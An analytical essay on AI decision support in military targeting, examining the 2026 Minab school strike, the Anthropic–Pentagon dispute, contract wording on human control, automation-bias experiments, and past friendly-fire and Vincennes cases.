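The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to a White House count cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the American strikes, and that in March the Pentagon made it a programme of record, which gives it long-term status.

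Many teams work at once, and planners chose many of the fixed sites long before the war, so we can't infer how long anyone spent reviewing each target from a rate of a thousand a day, or one every 86 seconds. Planners who had longer may not have used the time to check the targets.

NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* reports that Maven produced more than 1,000 strike options on the first day. If that figure and the number of targets struck are both right, commanders may have rejected very few options. But one target can have several options, and some reports may have confused proposals with strikes. The number of proposals people rejected, and their reasons, would be better evidence of human judgement than either total, but no such figure is public. Even if it were, a low rejection rate could result from careless review or good proposals.

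*The Pentagon Is Using Palantir AI to Bomb Thousands of Targets* quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, as promising that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review what they receive, so mistakes will follow. Both could be right, because a person can make the final decision after only a very brief review.

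Little public evidence shows whether the software makes strikes more accurate. Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at about 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are too old to show how Maven performed in 2026. They also measure object recognition, which is a different task from noticing that a former barracks has become a school.

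*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians, which rose over the period. The software may not have caused the rise, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017. Better comparisons will be hard to make because the American military says it has no way of knowing whether specific strikes used AI, according to Airwars, a British group that records civilian casualties.

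### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school for girls in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media, cited by KEYT, reported 168 children and 14 adults. President Trump at first tried to blame Iran, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*, but American officials have since told several news organisations that the United States was responsible.

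The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By the time of the attack it had its own walls and entrances, and satellite pictures had shown a playground and sports markings for years. It was still on an American target list, according to a *Washington Post* report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), probably because of an intelligence error.

Accounts of the strike's cause differ mainly over AI's role. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists for missing the changes in the satellite pictures and failing to record public information about the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, so an internet search might have prevented the strike. Albergotti concluded that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. According to Gizmodo, officials who spoke to the *New York Times* at about the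 same time also thought AI was unlikely to be the cause.

In September, Bloomberg reported a different account, from the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. According to Chennamkulath's (2026) summary in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, some analysts had noticed the changes at the site, but the information never reached the main targeting database. Officials familiar with the inquiry also blamed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. The Decoder reports that targeting staff missed an analyst's note about the site because two computer systems were not connected. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) also cites cuts in the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. Its headline overstates the article, which describes AI as one of several contributing factors.

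EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg's report that Maven recommended the school as a target. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a person made the final decision. If both are right, the case shows that human approval can fail to catch a bad recommendation.

The two explanations are fairly compatible. The school was on the list because people let the record go out of date. Reliance on software and a shortage of time could explain why nobody caught the mistake afterwards. It is unclear whether a slower review without AI would have done better. Albergotti points out that reviewers who had the old information and did not compare satellite pictures had little reason to doubt the target.

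A proper check seems to have been feasible, however. If analysts had spent ten minutes on each of the first day's 1,000 targets, comparing old and new pictures and searching the internet, the work would have taken 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. The school was not about to move, as a rocket crew might be, and the United States chose when to start the war. Even if surprise required striking many targets at once, analysts could have checked them over a longer period beforehand.

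A UN mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes. Whether any individual committed one depends on what that person knew, and the records that could show this are still secret.

The United States opened a formal investigation in March, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). The Pentagon assigned it to a general from outside CENTCOM. Lawmakers told reporters that the general had submitted an initial report in April and that CENTCOM had held it since, according to Egypt Independent. An official cited by KEYT said the case needed further examination because the failures went back years and involved several layers. The Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November. The reports of heavy reliance on AI therefore rest on unnamed officials' statements to journalists,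 and outsiders cannot tell how much weight the inquiry gave to that reliance.

CENTCOM has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software that compares each target with recent pictures and public maps could have flagged the school. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. The Pentagon's 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm did include instructions to use AI for this purpose, and Lawfare reports that the department hired about 166 people for the wider effort.

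### What the companies say

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault in Minab, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That may be true in the narrow sense that the program displayed the record it had. But a program can work as designed and still make an old record look current, for instance by not showing when it was last checked.

Palantir also holds that military customers should decide who makes which decision, according to *Palantir says militaries own AI targeting calls*, which summarises a BBC report. An army should not let a supplier write its rules of engagement. But the supplier helps decide what a reviewer sees first and how many clicks it takes to find contrary evidence, and these choices also affect how well the reviewer judges.

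Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target. Amodei's answer shows how little a supplier may know about how its model is used on a classified network. The supplier can restrict uses in its contract, but it will struggle to find out whether anyone has broken the restriction.

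### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over such restrictions just before the war. Claude was the first AI tool of its kind on the government's classified networks, according to Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. The Pentagon's January strategy called for models without restrictions on lawful uses, and the department pressed Anthropic to change its terms.

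Amodei refused, arguing that today's most advanced models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that the necessary oversight did not exist. The Pentagon's position also has some force, because an elected government, unlike a supplier, answers to voters for its wars. An army that depends on a company's consent could also lose a tool in the middle of a campaign.

On 27 February the government ended Anthropic's federal contract, according to The Cove. It also designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had previously used only for foreign adversaries, according to Channel 4 News. A federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington denied Anthropic an emergency stay. American forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran, which began the day after the contract ended.

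The two disputed restrictions would have made little difference to targeting in Iran. The public argument was about fully autonomous weapons, which need no human approval to strike. A model that summarised documents for Maven was not running such a weapon as long as a person approved each strike, and its reported military work was in a process where people approved the targets.

### What "requires human control" excludes

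A few hours after the designation, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The reported wording restricts use of OpenAI's system only if two conditions hold.

The two conditions are that the system would "independently direct autonomous weapons" and that law, regulation or department policy "requires human control" in that case. The first excludes most decision support. A model that proposes 500 buildings as targets to an officer is not directing anything independently, even if the officer approves 490 of them in one morning.

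The second condition, read literally, is hard to meet, because the Pentagon's directive refers to human judgement rather than human control, and American officials deny that the law of armed conflict requires human control. So on the government's reading, the clause might exclude almost nothing, even where the directive demands a great deal of human judgement.

A lawyer could argue for a broader reading, in which the off switch required by the Pentagon's "Governable" principle counts as a form of control. Under that reading, the Pentagon could not let the model direct a weapon that nobody can switch off, but it could still let the model choose targets for one with a working off switch. OpenAI might also argue that both sides meant "human control" loosely, to include human judgement, and other parts of the contract may support this.

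The Pentagon can change its own policy, so the limit might change too. A revised directive that used the words "human control" would make the clause much stronger, unless the contract refers to the policy in force at signing. Writing "human judgement or control" into the clause would have avoided much of the difficulty, but the clause still wouldn't cover software that only recommends targets.

### Treating the software as a weapon

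The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) wants to extend the American directive to the software that commands weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the decision to strike is moving from the drone to the programs that combine sensor data, assign targets and coordinate many drones at once. It would apply the term "autonomous weapon system" to any agent "capable of selecting and engaging targets without further intervention by a human operator", whether the agent is inside a munition or is software that commands one.

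Under the change, if a program picks a target and sends coordinates from an unarmed scout to a gun that fires automatically, officials could no longer treat the program as separate from the weapon. The program would need the testing and, in most cases, the senior review that the directive requires for weapons.

But the definition keeps the words "without further intervention", so it might not cover a program like Maven as long as an officer approves each target. CSIS also writes that the directive would cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That much broader wording might cover a program that only recommends targets, and perhaps one that schedules fuel deliveries to bombers. The Pentagon would have to choose between a definition that leaves out most decision-support software and one that covers far more software than three senior officials could sensibly review.

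CSIS wants American forces to build such software faster and start experimenting with autonomy now, with systematic evaluation of how the software behaves and where it fails. That evaluation could also help when software only recommends targets, whether or not anyone calls it a weapon.

A narrower option is to regulate attack planning instead of the weapon, as the Senate's defence bill would. This would cover AI recommendations whether or not the software counts as a weapon.

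### Slower decisions and better questions

The ICRC argued in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (2020) that AI tools should improve human decisions without replacing them, and that people should decide at human speed instead of machine speed.

Speed matters little when the target is a warehouse that has stood in the same place for twenty years, though commanders may object that a slower headquarters will lose to a faster one. Extra time helps only if reviewers get new information. Reviewers would have learned no more from ten minutes with the old record for Minab than from twenty seconds.

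The procedures in The Cove are more practical, because a unit could try them on its next exercise. The article proposes that the operator read out the recommendation and that a second person approve riskier strikes. Units would also flag a recommendation if the model's training data is suspect, engineers have recently updated the model, or a partner supplied the recommendation. A flagged strike could still go ahead, but it would require more documentation and a review afterwards. The legal officer would also ask the commander what they would ask if they had ten more seconds, which usefully gives a hesitant person an easy way to express a doubt.

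None of the three flags would clearly have caught the Minab error, because it came from old intelligence and not from a new model or a foreign partner. The legal officer's question about independent verification might have caught it if anyone had insisted on recent images. A fourth flag, for any target that nobody has checked against recent images, would be easy to add. But hundreds of flags might appear on the first day of a war, and a tired officer could learn to click past them as easily as past the recommendations.

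The Cove also recommends that armies review decision-support software again when engineers update, retrain or replace the model, and that they record the model, its confidence and the human checks for each AI-recommended strike. With these records, an army would know which strikes had used AI and could compare error rates between units, or find out whether reviewers who took longer rejected more bad targets.

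Hudson complains that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. A pause would put troops at risk if the same software was also helping to protect them, so the rule might stop only strikes on the kind of target involved. After Minab, CENTCOM could have continued to use Maven against missile launchers but suspended strikes on fixed sites with old records while analysts looked at new pictures of each one.

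## Do people exercise the judgement that the rules assume?

Putting a person between a machine and an attack helps only if the person notices when the machine is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead to errors of commission, such as an officer bombing a building because software wrongly labelled it a barracks, and errors of omission, such as a radar operator overlooking an aircraft because no alarm sounded. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject sound advice because it comes from a machine. It can be just as deadly, for example if an analyst dismisses a correct warning that a target is a clinic.

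Reliable machines seem to make automation bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. If an army improves its software, the machine may therefore make fewer errors, but reviewers may also become worse at catching the ones that remain. High stakes, by contrast, tend to make people reluctant to rely on machines, according to *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026).

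### Experiments on soldiers and cadets

*Black Box Warfare* (July 2026), by the Israeli legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky and two colleagues, reports two experiments that tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of an AI system used in targeting. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*, calls this "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion" but does not give the size of the gap. The gap closed when participants received more detailed information.

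Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but adds that this is a single study with clear limitations. The experiments compared trust in software with trust in people, and somebody who trusts both equally may be trusting both too much. Willingness to approve a strike is also different from the ability to tell a good recommendation from a bad one, so soldiers who approve fewer strikes when a machine recommends them are exercising better judgement only if they reject the bad recommendations.

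The West Point experiment by Kahn and colleagues comes closer to measuring that ability. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy each classified ten aircraft as friendly or enemy from the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail, with seven or ten seconds per picture. In most rounds they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. By design, about half of the advice was wrong. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all of whom had attended university and were no older than 25.

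| Result | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of the trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of the trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the civilians to make a mistake by following the AI. They were also much better at the task. Guessing would get half the answers right, and the civilians scored barely above that, so they had good reason to accept help. The cadets were still less likely to follow the AI's mistakes after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI, trust in it, age and sex.

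The figures on rejected advice are less convincing. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 easier rounds should have included it. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice. The paper acknowledges that its measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The true rate of aversion could be much lower than 44 per cent.

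The 702 civilians come from an earlier survey, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that a one-day course on AI could leave an officer more prone to automation bias than no course. In the 2026 comparison, knowledge of AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, but that analysis tested for a steady rise or fall and could have missed a curved relationship.

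### What a short experiment cannot show

The cadets volunteered in return for a tiny course bonus, and the median time to finish was twelve minutes. They were not under fire, and they had not seen the software be right for months on end, which is when, going by the 2016 review, automation bias should be strongest. The Israeli participants are closer to the people who use such systems, but they too were making decisions in an experiment. The two studies are decent evidence that military personnel don't automatically defer to a machine. They are much weaker evidence about how a trained crew would behave in its sixth month with software that has hardly ever failed.

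Results from civilians carry over even less well. They may exaggerate how readily trained people follow bad advice on a familiar task, and they leave out the effects of rank, fatigue and orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that if staff trust an algorithm more than it deserves because they are following the army's procedures, the resulting mistakes are the fault of senior officers, not of operator bias. On Gaza, they write that early reports of officers having only seconds to review Lavender's targets were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted.

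The aircraft task is also poor evidence of how well people check a language model's output. A cadet could compare a wing with a printed guide in a few seconds. According to the West Point paper, AI errors are now often plausible falsehoods. An officer who gets a fluent summary of 300 intelligence reports can check it properly only by reading many of them.

People lose vigilance and skill over periods far longer than twelve minutes. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist, studied both problems during more than 35 years of work with the Patriot air-defence system. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) quotes a general's description of the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching a screen for hours when nothing unusual happens, and a long run of successes makes them check less. When something goes wrong, they notice it late and have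 to work out what is happening before they can act.

Operators lose skill because the machine does the work that would have kept them in practice. Simulators help somewhat, but the extreme situations in which people most need to step in are hard to rehearse. The Army also moves Patriot operators to other jobs before they become truly proficient. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The same crew would still formally satisfy a rule that requires a human in or on the loop.

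### The Patriot shootings of 2003

A Patriot battery fires only when an operator authorises it in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft and killed three aircrew.

The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and displayed it as heading directly at the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query to check whether it was friendly but got no reply, almost certainly because the Tornado's transponder had failed without its crew knowing. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, believed they were under attack, and fired.

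The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the board of inquiry's findings, which identified several causes. Engineers had programmed the software to identify anti-radiation missiles by very broad criteria, based on missiles from around the world instead of the threat from Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. Codes for a second identification system were missing. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

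American investigators found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This seems fair to the crew, who took the care they were trained to take. But they still exercised very little judgement of their own, because the Army had taught them to rely on the software.

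Commanders then tried to add a human check before anything fired. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Soon afterwards, radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found an American F-18 and destroyed it.

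The officer had therefore given the order that led to the launch without deciding to attack anything. The officer either did not know what the order would do in that mode or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the interceptor in flight, a recommendation Hawley attributes to hindsight bias. The American directive's rules on controls are meant to prevent this sort of mistake.

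The Patriots also carried out their mission. They engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. In the same 30 days, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. The two shootings of friendly aircraft amount to about one per 20,000 sorties, but by Hawley's count they were two of the system's 11 engagements.

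The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also called for repairs to the identification system, which had performed poorly in many exercises, and for better data-sharing between air defences. The British board's superiors asked for a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing advised crews to operate the Patriot manually. Manual operation would be dangerous during a large missile attack, when there may be too many targets for people to handle one by one. Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks defending against such attacks requires a high level of automation, and he warns that operators who trust it too little can also fail.

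### The *Vincennes* and Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which combined radar tracks with transponder replies, recorded the aircraft climbing steadily on a route used by airliners. It also recorded a transponder code in a mode that civilian aircraft use and military aircraft can also use. But the crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them and gaining speed.

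The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) traced the mistaken identification of the airliner as an F-14 to one transponder reply, in a code that the crew associated with F-14s. An operator had queried the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military planes. The query stayed pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away, so the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

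A petty officer who was now sure that the aircraft was a fighter began reporting that it was descending, although his own display would have shown it climbing. Naval medical specialists suggested that the cause was "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort new information to fit the story they already believe. The officer advising the captain on air threats had the correct altitude on a console in front of him. He passed on the petty officer's reports without checking the console, because he had worked with the people making the reports and thought them reliable.

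Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He spent most of that time on a gun battle with Iranian boats, during which one of the ship's guns jammed. He held his fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, although his adviser had asked to engage. The first report that the aircraft was descending came 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire, and the large screens he was using could not show altitude.

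The inquiry does not support Kahn and colleagues' account of the case as algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and the ship first listed the airliner as "unidentified assumed hostile". The crew had accurate altitude data but seem to have ignored or misread it rather than distrusted it. The investigators did conclude, however, that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

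Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who ran Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it would have settled the matter, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. Crowe was right that a captain in battle cannot double-check every piece of data, but the captain's adviser could have checked the altitude by glancing at a console.

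The investigators recommended putting altitude on the large screens, making the transponder query follow the tracked aircraft and strengthening the position of the officer who coordinates air defence. They also wanted a study of stress in such crews, and exercises in which some incoming targets fly like airliners. The defence secretary announced psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Nobody was disciplined; Crist had sent the adviser a private letter of censure, but the secretary had it withdrawn.

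### Which remedies work

The evidence for training is mixed. The West Point comparison is consistent with military education reducing automation bias, but cadets differ from other young people in many ways, and the researchers did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the two shootings to its Patriot training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in later tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. The Army had not made the training much longer or kept crews in their jobs longer, so this shows only the limits of small changes to training.

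Telling the cadets how far to trust a machine affected their answers. They changed them 8.5 per cent of the time when the researchers described the source as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when they described it as still undergoing testing. For the matched civilians the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent, a difference too small to be meaningful. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But in the experiment the "tested" sources were wrong as often as the others. The cadets were responding sensibly to a label, and an army could presumably mislead them by putting a reassuring label on bad software. The experiment also described the testing in words, so it doesn't show how people would respond to a numerical confidence score.

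Explanations can improve how people use AI or make it worse. In the Israeli experiments, more information removed the soldiers' reluctance to rely on the software, and the researchers say it led to more thoughtful evaluations. But a 2025 review cited in the West Point paper found that explanations can make misplaced trust more likely when they are too simple or too hard to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. A useful test would give soldiers convincing explanations for wrong targets and count how many of those targets they approve.

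The same review found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the AI's output and verify it independently. Requiring officers to write down a reason before approving a target might do that, provided they cannot just cite the system's recommendation. The review concerns work with AI in general, so armies would still have to test written reasons on their own staff. Such tests would soon show whether officers write a new reason for each target or paste in an earlier one.

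Adding a second reviewer is the most intuitive remedy, though it may not prevent these mistakes. On the *Vincennes*, three other crew members supported the petty officer's belief that the aircraft was descending, and the US Department of Defense inquiry could not establish that they had reached it independently. People on a shared radio circuit can easily repeat one person's mistake. In the F-18 shooting, a second review was in place, but the officer in charge of it did not understand the controls. We can't tell from these cases how often a second reviewer helps, because investigators don't write reports about the aircraft that a second review saves.

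Slowing down would probably have saved the Tornado, since the software was about to receive better data. On the *Vincennes*, Rogers did wait, but the information he received in the extra time was worse. The West Point experiment cannot isolate the effect of time, because the harder and easier rounds differed in both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was visible.

Tempo also matters when every recommendation is correct. Shereshevsky and the Israeli lawyer Yuval Shany argue that armies have often shown restraint partly because they could not find more targets. In their illustration, a human-led process finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system finds 50 a day. Even if reviewers judged each target carefully and lawfully, the total destruction would be far greater. They consider presuming a strike unlawful if it relied on such software and the civilian harm exceeds a fixed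 threshold, or allowing these strikes only against high-value targets. Either rule would give an enemy a reason to hide more of its forces among civilians, as Shereshevsky acknowledges.

### Compared with what?

Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons tend to compare the machine with an idealised soldier who perceives accurately and reasons well. Real soldiers do neither reliably. The crew of the *Vincennes* were not deferring to a machine when they mistook an airliner for a fighter, and the gunship crew in Kunduz identified the wrong building without any AI.

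People's moral intuitions can also conflict with the law. In Danielson, Conway and Vonasch's *What I don't know can hurt you*, 2,204 people in five experiments considered a pilot who could destroy a dangerous target only by killing a bystander. Few endorsed the bombing when the bystander was an innocent civilian, but more than twice as many did when the bystander's identity was unknown. The law presumes that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian, so the uncertainty should have made no difference.

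*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), published by the Modern War Institute at West Point in October, gives a first-hand example from Ray Ramos, who led an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in. Snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one with a gunshot and the other with a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

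Ramos thinks that AI which combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but opposes letting it make the decision. In close combat, soldiers have to infer intentions from context, such as whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos argues that software only compares patterns and that more data will not fix this. On this view, lethal autonomy may work in less cluttered places, such as the open ocean or high altitude.

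The case for AI as an adviser follows fairly naturally from the story, but the case against letting it decide does not, because the person who made the mistake had experience, good information and trusted colleagues. That second argument rests on the general claim about intent, which is plausible for the child by the road but less relevant to a platoon that needed to know where its own people were. A simple device could block fire towards friendly positions without understanding anyone's intentions. Targets in the air are not always easy to judge either, since both Patriot shootings and the *Vincennes* disaster involved aircraft.

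A fair test would compare a person alone, the machine alone and the two together on the same cases. In an invented example with 100 images, each showing either a launcher or a lorry, an analyst alone gets 84 right and the software alone gets 90. The analyst then reviews the software's answers and overrules 12 of them, correcting four mistakes but making eight right answers wrong. Together they get 86, which is better than the analyst alone but worse than the software alone. If the analyst had overruled only eight answers and been right about six, they would have reached 94.

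Existing figures rarely allow this comparison. The Pentagon's separate accuracy figures for Maven and for human analysts do not show how well analysts do with Maven. The West Point experiment cannot show whether people improve on a good machine's results, because its machine was wrong half the time. An army could run all three tests on recorded cases before it fields a system, and repeat them with analysts at the end of a long shift. It should count wrongful strikes separately from missed targets, since a team that gets 94 out of 100 right could still hit more lorries than the analyst would alone.
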